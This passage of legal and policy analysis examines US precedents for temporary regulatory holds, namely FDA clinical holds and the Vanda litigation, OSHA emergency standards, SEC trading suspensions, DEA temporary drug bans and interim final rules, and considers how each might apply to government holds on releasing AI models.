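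A clinical hold stays in place even if FDA misses its 30-day deadline, although some trade sources say it lifts automatically. Under section 312.42(e) of the regulations, the sponsor may not proceed until FDA notifies it that the hold is over, "notwithstanding" the deadline. Before 1998, the regulation let some trials resume without further notice once the sponsor had made the required correction. FDA deleted the sentence allowing this in the same rule that added the deadline, explaining that it did not reflect the agency's practice.

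Under the 2000 guidance, the consequence of a missed deadline is that FDA phones the sponsor to discuss its progress. The agency plainly expected to miss some deadlines, since its goal was to answer 75% of complete responses on time in fiscal 1998 and 90% in each of the next four years. The APA lets courts order action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, so a sponsor could ask a court to compel an answer, but FDA might then refuse again to lift the hold.

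The mistake is easy to make because the process contains two 30-day periods. If FDA doesn't respond within 30 days of a sponsor's first application, the trial may begin, but once FDA has imposed a hold, the trial remains barred even if the second period passes without a reply. This protects patients from a trial that restarts only because a reviewer was busy, but it leaves the sponsor to bear the consequences of the agency's delay.

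A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can also appeal within FDA, but the trial remains on hold during the appeal. The agency tried a formal appeals process before 1987 and found that sponsors rarely used it successfully. It replaced that process with an ombudsman for procedural complaints, informal discussion of scientific disputes and more use of outside advisers.

The regulations set no maximum length for a hold. If all the trials under an application remain on hold for a year, FDA may give the sponsor 30 days to object and then declare the application inactive, mostly for administrative reasons.

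To terminate an application, FDA must normally propose doing so in writing, give the sponsor 30 days to reply, and offer a hearing if it rejects the reply. It can skip these steps only when there is an immediate and substantial danger to people's health, and must still offer a hearing afterwards. The lighter procedure for holds makes sense if they are short, but a sponsor that spends years on hold suffers much of the harm of termination without becoming entitled to a hearing.

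### How common holds are, and how long they last

The most complete count covers every initial application that FDA's main drug centre received in fiscal 2013. The agency put 125 of the 1,410 applications, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. Reviewers most often cited manufacturing and product quality, then problems with the clinical plan, then toxicology. Hold rates differed little between rare and common diseases or between commercial and research sponsors.

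More than half of the held applications became active within a year. Some sponsors of the rest may have given up or taken months to reply, so FDA was not necessarily refusing them for the whole year. The count usefully includes applications that nobody announced, but it covers a single year more than a decade ago and leaves out holds on trials that had already started.

In *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues at FDA's drug centre studied manufacturing problems in more recent applications. They searched the quality reviews of more than 1,000 applications received between June 2016 and June 2021, and classified the problems in 147 commercial and 211 research applications that had gone on hold. The study is useful for learning what goes wrong in manufacturing, but not for estimating how often FDA imposes holds. The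 drug centre receives about 1,500 initial applications a year, so the study can't have covered them all, and its abstract does not explain how the applications were chosen. About a third of the applications in the study were on hold, but the share of all trials that FDA stops is almost certainly different.

The best available figures on how long holds last come from cancer drugs. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) found 39 holds that had become public between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 29 concerned toxicity, seven concerned manufacturing and three had other causes. The toxicity holds took a median of 74 days to resolve, and the manufacturing holds took 108. FDA's time limits can account for much of this. The agency has 30 days to explain a hold and another 30 to answer the sponsor's response, so a hold can last 60 days even if the sponsor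 replies on the day the letter arrives.

These 39 holds are not a representative sample of all holds. FDA generally keeps trial applications confidential, so outsiders usually learn of a hold from the sponsor. A small listed company whose value depends on one drug has to tell its investors, but a university or a private company may say nothing. A large company with dozens of projects may not consider one hold worth announcing. The sample probably also misses holds that FDA and the sponsor resolved within days. If the medians leave out holds that were still unresolved, they make the typical hold look shorter than it is.

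Disclosure may also help explain why toxicity dominates this sample while manufacturing was the most common reason for holds in 2013, although the two counts also differ in the diseases and research stages they cover. The share-price figures, too, cover only holds that investors heard about. After a toxicity hold, small and medium-sized companies lost a median of 15% of their market value, and large ones lost nothing.

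### Vanda's dispute with FDA

Vanda Pharmaceuticals has been fighting FDA since 2018 over tradipitant, a drug it licensed from Eli Lilly. The opinion of the court that first heard the dispute, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (on FindLaw), sets out the history. In September 2016 Vanda applied to test the drug for gastroparesis, a chronic stomach disorder that causes nausea and vomiting. It had studied tradipitant in rats for six months and in dogs for three, and FDA allowed a four-week human trial. In April 2018 Vanda proposed to extend treatment by 12 months, but FDA wanted a nine-month study in a non-rodent species first. The following month FDA accepted an eight-week extension, for about three months of treatment in all, but would not allow a longer one.

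Vanda proposed the 12-month extension twice more. On 19 December 2018, FDA imposed a partial hold on the extension because the company lacked adequate animal data for trials longer than three months. FDA wrote that nine-month studies "are required" under international guidance it had adopted. That guidance was supposed to be non-binding, and FDA had never put it through notice-and-comment rulemaking.

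Vanda sued in February 2019. It argued that FDA had treated the guidance as law, had not given an adequate scientific reason, and had never determined that tradipitant posed an unreasonable risk (FDA Law Blog, *Vanda Has A Bone to Pick with FDA*, 2019). The statute did not require that determination, because section 505(i)(3) also allows holds for reasons set by regulation, including insufficient information. Vanda's argument about the guidance was stronger. Just over a week after Vanda sued, FDA asked the court to send the case back to the agency so that it could explain its decision properly.

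Vanda agreed to this but asked the judge to cancel the hold in the meantime. The judge refused and paused the lawsuit until 28 April. According to *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* (Koblitz, 2019), he doubted that he had the power to cancel the hold at that stage, thought FDA could probably fix its procedural errors, and gave weight to the possible danger to patients. Koblitz, a lawyer who writes about FDA, objected that a company should not have to sue to get a reasoned explanation. Many small companies could not afford to sue.

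FDA then wrote a much longer justification and kept the hold. It pointed to signs of toxicity in Vanda's three-month dog studies, inconsistent results between two strains of rat, and a similar drug called casopitant. It also cited research showing that longer animal studies can reveal harms that shorter ones miss.

On 31 January 2020 Judge John Bates, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled for FDA. Vanda had complained that the agency invented its reasons after the lawsuit began. Bates found that officials had discussed the dog results in December 2018, before Vanda sued, so the new document expanded on an existing reason. He also held that FDA did not have to provide notice and comment, because it was no longer relying on the guidance as a binding rule. The demand for a nine-month study applied only to this application, so it was an adjudication. The ruling supports treating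 a hold on one product as an order under the APA, even when the agency might apply the same reasoning to the next product.

Bates reviewed the science under the Supreme Court's instruction that judges be "at [their] most deferential" towards an agency's expert judgements at the frontiers of science. He asked whether the evidence permitted FDA's decision, not whether nine months was the best choice. He also faulted Vanda for never using the procedures open to it after FDA imposed the hold. Vanda could have sent FDA its additional studies with a written request to remove the hold, or begun a formal appeal.

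The ruling gives FDA less freedom than it may appear to. Koblitz (2020), in *Paw Shucks*, wrote that deference to FDA's scientific expertise is almost impossible to overcome without clear error or malfeasance. But FDA had dog studies with worrying results, and notes showing that its staff had worried about them at the time. If it had had only the guidance, the judge would have had much less to defer to. The decision also comes from a district judge, so other courts do not have to follow it. *Loper Bright* probably does little to weaken the ruling, because most of Bates's reasoning concerned FDA's factual findings and not the meaning of the statute.

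Vanda won a 2025 case against FDA over another of its drugs, a proposed treatment for jet lag. FDA had refused to approve that use and had denied Vanda a hearing. *Lessons From Vanda v. FDA* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) reports that the D.C. Circuit agreed FDA could skip a hearing when an application plainly could not succeed, but found that Vanda's experts had raised a real dispute. Clinical holds differ mainly in procedure, because a sponsor facing one has no right to seek a hearing. An applicant for approval does have that right, and the court could ask whether FDA had good grounds to refuse the hearing.

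### Seven years on hold

The limit on long trials continued to affect tradipitant after the 2020 ruling. FDA refused Vanda's request for fast-track status, which brings more help and quicker review from the agency. Vanda complained that FDA had refused because the company lacked safety data on chronic use, which the hold prevented it from collecting, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Fast Track Designation Policy Faces Unusual Legal Challenge*. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in December 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Review of FDA Denial of Vanda Stomach Drug* (2025).

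FDA also rejected tradipitant for gastroparesis in September 2024, partly because it wanted longer-term safety data, according to BioSpace's *After Letter to Commissioner, FDA Finally Gives Vanda Reason for Rejection*. Vanda faced obstacles besides the hold, since FDA found the evidence of effectiveness unpersuasive and one of the company's Phase 3 trials had failed.

Vanda was meanwhile developing the drug for motion sickness, and FDA barred studies longer than 12 weeks for that use too. The company also sued over that restriction, but dropped the case in October 2025 under a wider settlement. FDA agreed in the settlement to speed up its review of the partial hold, which Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes* calls "longstanding". The review was due by 26 November. Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) announced that FDA had asked for nine more days because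 of changes in the agency's leadership.

FDA lifted the motion-sickness hold on tradipitant on 4 December 2025. It accepted Vanda's argument that people take the drug for occasional episodes rather than a chronic condition, so a further six-month dog study was unnecessary. RTTNews' *FDA removes partial clinical hold on tradipitant for motion sickness* traces the restriction to the decision of December 2018, which would mean it lasted about two weeks short of seven years. Soon after lifting the hold, FDA approved the drug for motion sickness under the name Nereus.

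FDA again refused to approve the drug for gastroparesis in March 2026, and on 27 April Vanda filed a new suit over a partial hold on long-term studies in those patients. Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that FDA gave two reasons for the hold, both of which Vanda disputes. The case still appears to be pending.

FDA's defenders can fairly say that Vanda prolonged the original hold. If the company had started the nine-month dog study when it first sued, the dosing would have ended before Bates ruled. Vanda was entitled to object that the study would kill dogs for no good scientific purpose, but it chose to keep arguing instead of supplying the data. The motion-sickness hold is harder to defend on this ground. FDA eventually lifted it without requiring the dog study, because it changed its view of how people would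 use the drug. The review that ended the hold took about two months once FDA had agreed to a date.

A clinical hold has no time limit and ends only when FDA is satisfied, which is why both the median of 74 days in the cancer sample and the seven years in Vanda's case are possible. A hold may last only weeks if FDA and the sponsor agree on what is wrong and the sponsor can fix it, but it can continue for as long as they disagree about whether anything is wrong. A fixed expiry date would force the agency to decide, but it might also allow a dangerous trial to go ahead because the evidence arrived late.

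### What drug law makes possible

The clinical hold depends on other parts of drug law that an agency elsewhere might not have. The most basic is the duty to file. The sponsor must submit an application and then wait up to 30 days before starting the trial, so FDA knows about the trial in advance and reviewers can find a problem before anyone takes the drug.

The application also gives FDA evidence. Sponsors must hand over their animal, chemical and manufacturing data at the start, investigate safety problems promptly and report on the trial every year. They generally have 15 days to tell FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The agency has its own toxicologists to read all this, and its files on similar drugs allowed it to compare tradipitant with casopitant. Without such duties on companies, an agency could not easily hold a product for "insufficient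 information", because the company could reply that no law required it to provide any.

Both depend on the ban on distributing unapproved drugs, which Congress has already enacted. A hold only has to keep a trial from using an exception to that ban. An agency regulating a product that is lawful to sell by default, as software generally is, would first need a law that let it impose a ban. Drug companies also have a strong reason to obey a hold even when they think it is wrong, because they will later need the same agency's permission to sell the drug.

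## 1970 to 2022: emergency powers with a time limit written into the statute

A clinical hold can last for years because the drug act sets no time limit on it. In some other fields, Congress has let an agency act at once against a stated danger, but only for a limited time. The Supreme Court has ruled on three of these powers, which let the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue emergency workplace standards, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stop trading in a company's stock, and the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug.

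### Emergency standards for workplaces

Before issuing a standard, OSHA ordinarily proposes it, takes comments and holds a public hearing if someone objects and requests one. Section 6(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (29 U.S.C. 655(c)) lets the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, issue an emergency temporary standard that binds employers as soon as it appears in the Federal Register. The Secretary must find that employees face "grave danger" from harmful substances or new hazards, and that the standard is "necessary" to protect them. Section 6(c) applies "without regard to" the APA's procedures, so OSHA doesn't also need good cause under the APA.

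The time limit is less clear than summaries of the law suggest. Section 6, which OSHA publishes as *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, keeps an emergency standard in effect "until superseded" by a permanent one and requires the Secretary to issue the permanent standard within six months. It has no provision for a missed deadline. OSHA (1983) read the section as limiting an emergency standard to six months, and courts have read it the same way. The Act has no renewal procedure, so OSHA can keep the emergency standard's requirements in force only by finishing the permanent standard.

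A deadline like this puts pressure on an agency but can't make it finish a permanent standard. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19. That December it concluded it could not complete a permanent one in time, and withdrew nearly all of the emergency standard. Nurses' unions asked the D.C. Circuit to order OSHA to issue a permanent standard, and the court refused.

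Anyone harmed by an emergency standard has about 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The standard stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The agency must support its findings with "substantial evidence," which is somewhat harder to meet than the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test. OSHA used the power nine times before the pandemic. Opponents challenged six of those standards in court, and only one survived in full.

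### The asbestos case

In November 1983 OSHA cut the limit on asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. Using studies of about 53,000 workers, it estimated that six months at the lower limit would eventually prevent 210 deaths, or 80 if it excluded deaths it could prevent by enforcing the existing limit. Asbestos manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the new limit while it heard the case.

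In *Asbestos Information Association/North America v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, Judge Jolly (1984) accepted much of OSHA's position. He was willing to treat 80 deaths as a grave danger, and he rejected the manufacturers' argument that an agency needs new information to declare an emergency, because requiring it would punish workers for the agency's earlier inaction. OSHA only had to explain why it was acting when it did, and it pointed to a risk assessment it had finished that July.

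But Jolly counted only the harm from exposure during the standard's six months, which made OSHA's evidence much weaker. The studies had measured the effects of long-term exposure, so OSHA had to scale its estimates down from a 45-year working life to one-ninetieth of that time, and this magnified the uncertainty. Jolly also doubted OSHA's estimate that the standard would save 80 lives. OSHA expected 57 of those lives to be saved in drywall construction, where its own data showed that three-quarters of workers already breathed less asbestos than the new limit allowed. Removing three-quarters of the 57 left about 40 deaths prevented across all industries. This correction is rough because it assumes OSHA had spread the expected benefit evenly over all drywall workers. Jolly thought public comment should test disputed calculations like these.

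OSHA also failed to show that the emergency standard was necessary. It expected most employers to comply by giving workers respirators, which existing rules already required many of them to do. Its lawyers replied that the respirator rule could not be enforced in construction and demolition without air measurements. Jolly thought fear of losing an enforcement case hardly justified using OSHA's "most dramatic weapon".

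OSHA then went through ordinary rulemaking and in June 1986 lowered the limit to 0.2 fibres, stricter than the emergency standard. The D.C. Circuit upheld its findings on risk and feasibility, though not every part of the new rule, according to ELR's *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock* (1988). The evidence of lifetime harm therefore supported a permanent standard, even though it had failed to support a six-month one. OSHA had told Jolly's court that it could finish ordinary rulemaking within a year, but the new limit took effect more than two and a half years after the emergency standard appeared.

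A 90-day hold on an AI model could run into the same difficulty, because evidence that advanced AI will be dangerous over the next decade would not show what a 90-day delay would prevent. But Jolly counted deaths that would happen decades later, provided the exposure happened within the six months. By that reasoning, a court could count misuse that came after the 90 days if, without the hold, the developer would have published the model's weights within that period.

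### The vaccine-or-test rule

On 5 November 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard requiring employers with at least 100 workers to have each worker either get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take a weekly test and wear a mask. The standard covered about 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent 250,000 hospital admissions in six months.

In January 2022 the Supreme Court voted six to three to stay the standard in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (*NFIB v. OSHA*). The majority read the Act as covering the dangers of work, whereas people could catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a football match. It required clear authority from Congress for a measure this large, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine. OSHA could still regulate workplaces where the job itself increased the risk, such as virus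 laboratories or very crowded sites. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court allowed a vaccination rule for healthcare facilities.

The majority declined to weigh the lives saved against the costs, and in a footnote it left open whether OSHA had shown grave danger and necessity. OSHA could therefore have lost even with conclusive evidence of an emergency, and an agency that used a general safety statute to hold back an AI model could lose the same way.

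The three dissenting justices argued that a virus spreading through workplaces was plainly a "new hazard", and that employees have little control over whom they work beside. Pandya, in *How Not to Read the OSH Act*, calls the majority's reading "embarrassingly flimsy". He argues that the Court ignored the Act's own definition of a standard and added a limit that Congress had left out. The critics have a good textual argument, since section 6(c) does not exclude hazards that workers also meet elsewhere. An agency planning a new emergency rule would still have to assume that the Court will keep following the majority's approach.

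The Court only predicted that OSHA would lose, but OSHA withdrew the emergency standard less than two weeks later. *OSHA and Public Health* credits the standard with speeding up vaccinations in the weeks before the Court acted. A short emergency measure can change what people do even if it later proves unlawful, which is one reason courts are wary of such measures.

### Ten days without trading

Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can suspend trading in a company's stock if "in its opinion" the public interest and the protection of investors require it. The SEC doesn't have to warn the company or hold a hearing. The suspension can last up to 10 business days, while the version in force in the 1970s allowed up to 10 days.

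The SEC used to renew these orders when they ran out. In April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin. Canadian police suspected somebody of manipulating the company's stock. The SEC issued 37 orders in a row, which kept the stock off the market for just over a year. An earlier series had lasted about 14 months. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, challenged the second series and argued his own case in the Supreme Court.

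All nine justices agreed in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC had exceeded its authority. Justice Rehnquist, writing for six of them, called summary suspension "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact". He read ten days as the maximum suspension for any single set of circumstances. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress had required notice and a hearing for longer suspensions. Rehnquist concluded that Congress had meant the ten days to cover an emergency while the SEC prepared a slower remedy, such as asking a court for an injunction.

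The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence. Rehnquist replied that Congress had weighed that problem and decided that ten days was enough. The SEC also pointed out that it had renewed suspensions since 1944 and that a Senate committee had accepted the practice in 1963. Rehnquist did not think that a few remarks in committee documents could change the statute's meaning, and said the SEC should ask Congress if it needed longer. Justice Blackmun gave the history more weight and would have allowed occasional renewals, for example when the SEC could not inform investors of a suspected fraud within ten days.

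The decision does not clearly forbid a second suspension based on new facts, such as the discovery of an unrelated fraud. Justice Brennan feared that this gap would make the ruling useless unless the SEC gave reasons for each order. The SEC had kept one stock suspended for 13 years, and its public notices had contained little beyond the statutory formula, so investors could not tell whether anything had changed.

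This opening could be important for AI because developers often update their models. Under a statute like section 12(k), an agency could not keep reissuing a 30-day hold based on the same tests, but it might argue that a new version of the model or a newly discovered ability created new circumstances. The developer would answer that a small update had left the original concern unchanged. A court could decide who was right only if the agency had explained both orders.

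*Sloan* also makes it harder for an agency to avoid review by letting an order expire. Courts normally dismiss disputes that are over, and the suspensions had ended before the Court heard the case. The Court decided it anyway because the orders expired before anyone could finish litigating them and Sloan could reasonably expect to face them again. A developer that had been through one hold and was likely to face another could make the same argument.

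Congress has since allowed limited extensions for a related power. In a major market disturbance, the SEC can issue emergency orders for 10 business days. If it finds that the emergency continues, it can extend them to at most 30 calendar days in total. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) proposed 30 business days, with up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances, but the law Congress passed in 2004 set the shorter limit. The U.S. Code still doesn't allow the SEC to extend the suspension of a single stock.

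A company can ask an appeals court to review a suspension, but the court can pause it only after holding a hearing and finding that the SEC acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. By then, the ten business days will usually have run out. The damage to the stock can last much longer. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks* (2026) warns that a temporary suspension can become "a practical death sentence for a stock". For shares traded outside the main exchanges, brokers generally can't resume publishing prices until one of them has reviewed current information about the company, and sometimes no broker thinks the review is worth the effort.

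### Temporary bans on new drugs

Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, with the heaviest penalties for those in schedule I. In the early 1980s the government typically needed 6 to 12 months to add a drug. Chemists used the delay to sell "designer drugs", which had similar effects to banned drugs but a slightly different composition. Congress responded in 1984 with section 811(h) of title 21, which lets the Attorney General schedule a drug temporarily when doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General has delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

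Before temporarily banning a drug, the DEA must consider the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. It must also publish a notice at least 30 days before the ban takes effect and consider any comments from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Secretary can veto a permanent listing but not a temporary one. Temporary bans originally lasted one year, with six more months if the DEA had started the permanent process. According to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, Congress lengthened the ban to two years and the extension to one year in 2012. The DEA's regulation, as published by FindLaw, allows the extension only while permanent proceedings are pending.

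In 1987 the DEA temporarily banned a stimulant called Euphoria. Its agents later found a laboratory for making the drug in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. The couple argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given the Attorney General the legislative power to define crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Touby v. United States* (O'Connor 1991). Under the nondelegation doctrine, when Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Court found that the statute's "imminent hazard" standard easily met this test. The Court did not decide whether criminal penalties require more specific guidance, because the statute's required factors, notice and separate findings for schedule I would be enough even if they did.

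*Touby* is useful for drafting a statute on holds for AI models. Justice Gorsuch cited it in his *NFIB* concurrence when he argued that OSHA's reading of section 6(c) would give the agency almost unlimited discretion and probably make the law unconstitutional. An AI statute that listed the dangers an agency must find and the evidence it must consider would be much closer to the drug statute in *Touby*.

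The Toubys also objected that section 811(h) bars judicial review of a temporary ban. O'Connor replied that the bar only postponed a challenge for up to 18 months, until a permanent order that courts could review, and that defendants could meanwhile challenge the ban at their criminal trials. These answers are less reassuring now that the wait can last three years. Under a hold with the same bar, an AI developer that wanted a ruling sooner would have to release the model and risk prosecution.

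The 30-day notice can give the public a chance to object before a ban takes effect, much as a comment period would. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that many people take for pain. After a public outcry, the agency withdrew the plan in October and invited comments. But the notice also lets sellers keep selling for a month, and a similar notice would give an AI developer a month to publish a model's weights.

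If the DEA needs more than three years, it has to go to Congress. In February 2018 the agency temporarily banned a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban by statute when it was about to expire in 2020, and extended it several more times before making it permanent in July 2025. The process was slow and untidy, but elected legislators made the decision each time, as the Court in *Sloan* had wanted.

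Section 811 also shows how Congress can waive the good-cause requirement in advance. PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §811* summarises a separate provision for newly approved medicines that people might abuse. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services recommends controls, the Attorney General must issue an interim final rule within 90 days and offer a chance for a hearing afterwards. The statute says the Attorney General need not show good cause, so a court does not have to decide whether an emergency exists.

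| | Emergency workplace standard | Suspension of one stock | Temporary drug ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required finding | Grave danger to employees, and a standard necessary to protect them | SEC's opinion that the public interest and investor protection require it | Necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety |
| Advance notice | None | None | 30 days |
| Time limit | Six months | 10 business days | Two years |
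| Renewal | None; OSHA must issue a permanent standard | None on the same facts | One more year while permanent proceedings are pending |
| Court review | Appeals court, immediately; substantial evidence | Appeals court; no stay without a hearing and a finding that the order is unlawful | None until a permanent order, except as a defence to prosecution |

### Acting before a hearing

Even when a statute lets an agency act immediately, the Constitution may require it to hear from the affected company. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts mostly apply this to decisions about particular people or companies, so it matters more for a hold on one model than for a rule covering a whole industry. Courts usually require a hearing before the loss, but the Supreme Court has long made exceptions.

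In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials had seized shipments of a harmless food supplement because they believed its sales booklet made misleading health claims. The law let officials order several seizures at once if they found probable cause, without first hearing from the company. The Supreme Court upheld this because the company could contest each seizure in court afterwards. It held that a later hearing was enough where only property was at stake, even though the seizures could badly damage the business in the meantime.

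*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplied the test courts now generally use. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits before he could have an oral hearing. The Court weighed how much the loss mattered to him, the risk of a mistake that further safeguards would prevent, and the burden on the government of providing them. It ruled against Eldridge because he had been able to respond in writing, the decision depended mainly on medical reports, and he would receive back payments if he later won. A developer would probably have a stronger claim on that last point, since the government would not normally compensate it for sales lost to a mistaken hold. The agency's best answer would be that releasing a dangerous model could do irreversible harm.

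The Court considered how long an agency can delay the later hearing in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had suspended James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to the agency. The statute promised a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court unanimously accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision. It relied heavily on the grand jury's charge, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was "not baseless". An AI agency would have no grand jury, but test results from an outside evaluator could provide a similar, if weaker, check on its judgement.

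None of this settles how long a hold could last without a hearing. The *Sloan* majority did not decide the due process question. Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, thought even a one-year suspension without notice or a hearing obviously violated due process. A much shorter suspension can also be unlawful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court let the state suspend him first but held that he was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards, because under New York's procedure he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. A 30-day hold on an AI model would have the same defect if the hearing were on day 45.

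## 2003 to 2025: interim rules in practice, the pandemic and the Little Sisters decision

Most agencies have no emergency statute like those of OSHA, the SEC and the Drug Enforcement Administration. When they want a rule to take effect before they take comments, they often issue an interim final rule under the APA. Such a rule is temporary only if the agency later replaces it, and researchers have found that agencies often never do.

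### How often agencies skip the proposal

In 2012 GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules (those with large economic effects) and about 44% of other rules without proposing them first. The estimate was based on a sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 through 2010.

Most of these rules had little to do with emergencies. Many of the smaller ones were routine, such as new operating hours for drawbridges in Florida. GAO looked more closely at 123 of the major rules, 92 of which cited good cause. Agencies described an emergency in only 19 of the 92. More often they said that a law had set a deadline that left no time for comments (36 rules) or had already prescribed the rule's content (31). About 70% of the 123 rules at least partly concerned federal payments, such as disaster aid, which a comment period would have delayed.

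The 35% figure therefore doesn't show that agencies often use good cause to stop companies from doing something dangerous. One of the few rules in the study that resembles a safety hold is the Interior Department's interim rule on offshore drilling, published almost six months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

In August 2026 GAO published a second study, covering January 2013 to January 2025. GAO reviewed 116 major interim final rules and 12 major direct final rules, none of which had started as a proposal. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules, or 71%. For 75 of the 82, they argued that taking comments first would be contrary to the public interest, and for 53 that it would be impracticable, often giving both reasons for the same rule. Only three of the 116 relied on the exemption for military and foreign affairs. GAO recorded the agencies' reasons but did not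 judge whether they were good enough.

Agencies seem to have used interim rules somewhat less in the later period, even with the pandemic included. Interim rules made up about 15% of major rules in the earlier period, according to the Congressional Research Service, and about 10% in the later one. The broader figures from the two studies, 35% and about 11%, are not directly comparable. The 35% covers every rule issued without a proposal, for which agencies had used 109 different terms, while the 128 rules behind the 11% include only those that agencies labelled interim or direct final.

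### How often agencies finish

Agencies had invited comments on 77 of the 123 major rules in the 2012 study. By June 2012, they had not published a follow-up rule or a reply to comments for 26 of those 77, about a third. The public had commented on at least 15 of the 26. One of these rules defined a "pre-existing condition" under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and drew 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that about 4,100 of them concerned a single aspect of the rule, and that the comments had informed later guidance. Commenters could not tell from the public record whether anyone had considered their arguments.

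Agencies followed up on the other 51 rules and changed the text of 31, most often in response to comments. For example, the Department of Homeland Security took almost two years to drop two requirements from its 2009 interim rule on screening air cargo. The change made the rule cheaper to follow. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) conceded in 1983 that late comments are less likely to change an agency's mind, but these results suggest that they still matter fairly often. The share of rules changed may overstate their influence, because agencies that see something to fix have more reason to issue a follow-up rule.

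Between 2013 and January 2025, agencies invited comments on 115 of the 116 major interim rules and received them on 109, with totals ranging from one to more than 120,000 per rule. GAO presents this as an improvement on the finding of its earlier study, in which agencies had invited comments on only 63% of major rules issued without a proposal. Much of the improvement comes from how GAO chose the rules, because agencies nearly always invite comments on interim final rules, while the earlier sample included final rules that agencies had no intention of revisiting.

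Agencies followed 52 of the 116 interim rules with a final rule, and in 49 of those cases they documented how they had considered the comments. They never issued a final rule for the other 64 (55%). Some of these probably belonged to short-lived pandemic programmes, for which a final rule would have served little purpose, but others may still be in force.

*Interim Final Rules* (2020), from the American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, gives a higher figure. Of 1,392 interim rules issued since late 1993, agencies had replaced only 540, leaving 852, or 61%. The group counted "significant" rules, a wider category than major ones, and traced each by its identification number through the database of the White House office that reviews them. A rule would therefore appear unfinished if the agency finished it under a new number or the White House did not review the final version. The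 group also counted an interim rule as replaced if the agency had only issued another interim rule, which lowers the figure.

GAO's figure of about a third for 2003 to 2010 is lower partly because GAO used a more generous test. It left out rules whose content the agency could not choose, and it counted answers to comments that appeared in any later proposal or notice. Because the studies differ, it is hard to tell whether agencies have become worse at finishing rules.

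Some interim rules remain unreplaced because they are new. The American Action Forum found that 88% of the first Trump administration's interim rules had not been replaced, but it counted them in December 2020, when many were only months old. Newness does not explain why 61% of the Clinton administration's rules remained unreplaced, since they were at least 19 years old by then. The share was 49% for George W. Bush and 69% for Barack Obama. The law professor Michael Asimow had earlier found that between 42% and 53% were unfinished, using three sample quarters from the late 1980s and 1990s.

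The American Action Forum points out that agencies face no penalty for leaving an interim rule in place, and suggests that Congress make every interim rule expire after a fixed period, such as three years. Without such a limit, an interim rule that let the government hold back AI models could last for years without the agency responding to developers' comments.

### The pandemic

Agencies tend to issue more interim rules after a national shock. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that the average rose from 62 a year in 1998–2000 to 80 in 2001–2003, and nearly doubled after the financial crisis, from 39 to 71. The pandemic had a much larger effect on major rules. According to GAO, agencies issued between three and ten major interim and direct final rules a year from 2013 to 2019, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021.

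Agencies issued 55 interim final rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41. Thirty of the 55 set the terms of the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses to keep paying their staff. Congress had told the Small Business Administration to write those 30 rules without advance notice, but the agency also claimed good cause in 16 of them, presumably as a backup legal justification. Companies that wanted the loans had little reason to sue over a missing comment period, so courts reviewed only a small part of the pandemic's emergency rulemaking.

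The most important test came in the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). On 5 November 2021 the Secretary of Health and Human Services issued an interim final rule for hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. It required them to ensure that their staff were vaccinated against COVID-19, with medical and religious exemptions, and affected about ten million workers. The Secretary argued that waiting for comments would endanger patients because the Delta variant was spreading and winter was coming. Two groups of states sued, and district courts in Louisiana and Missouri blocked the rule.

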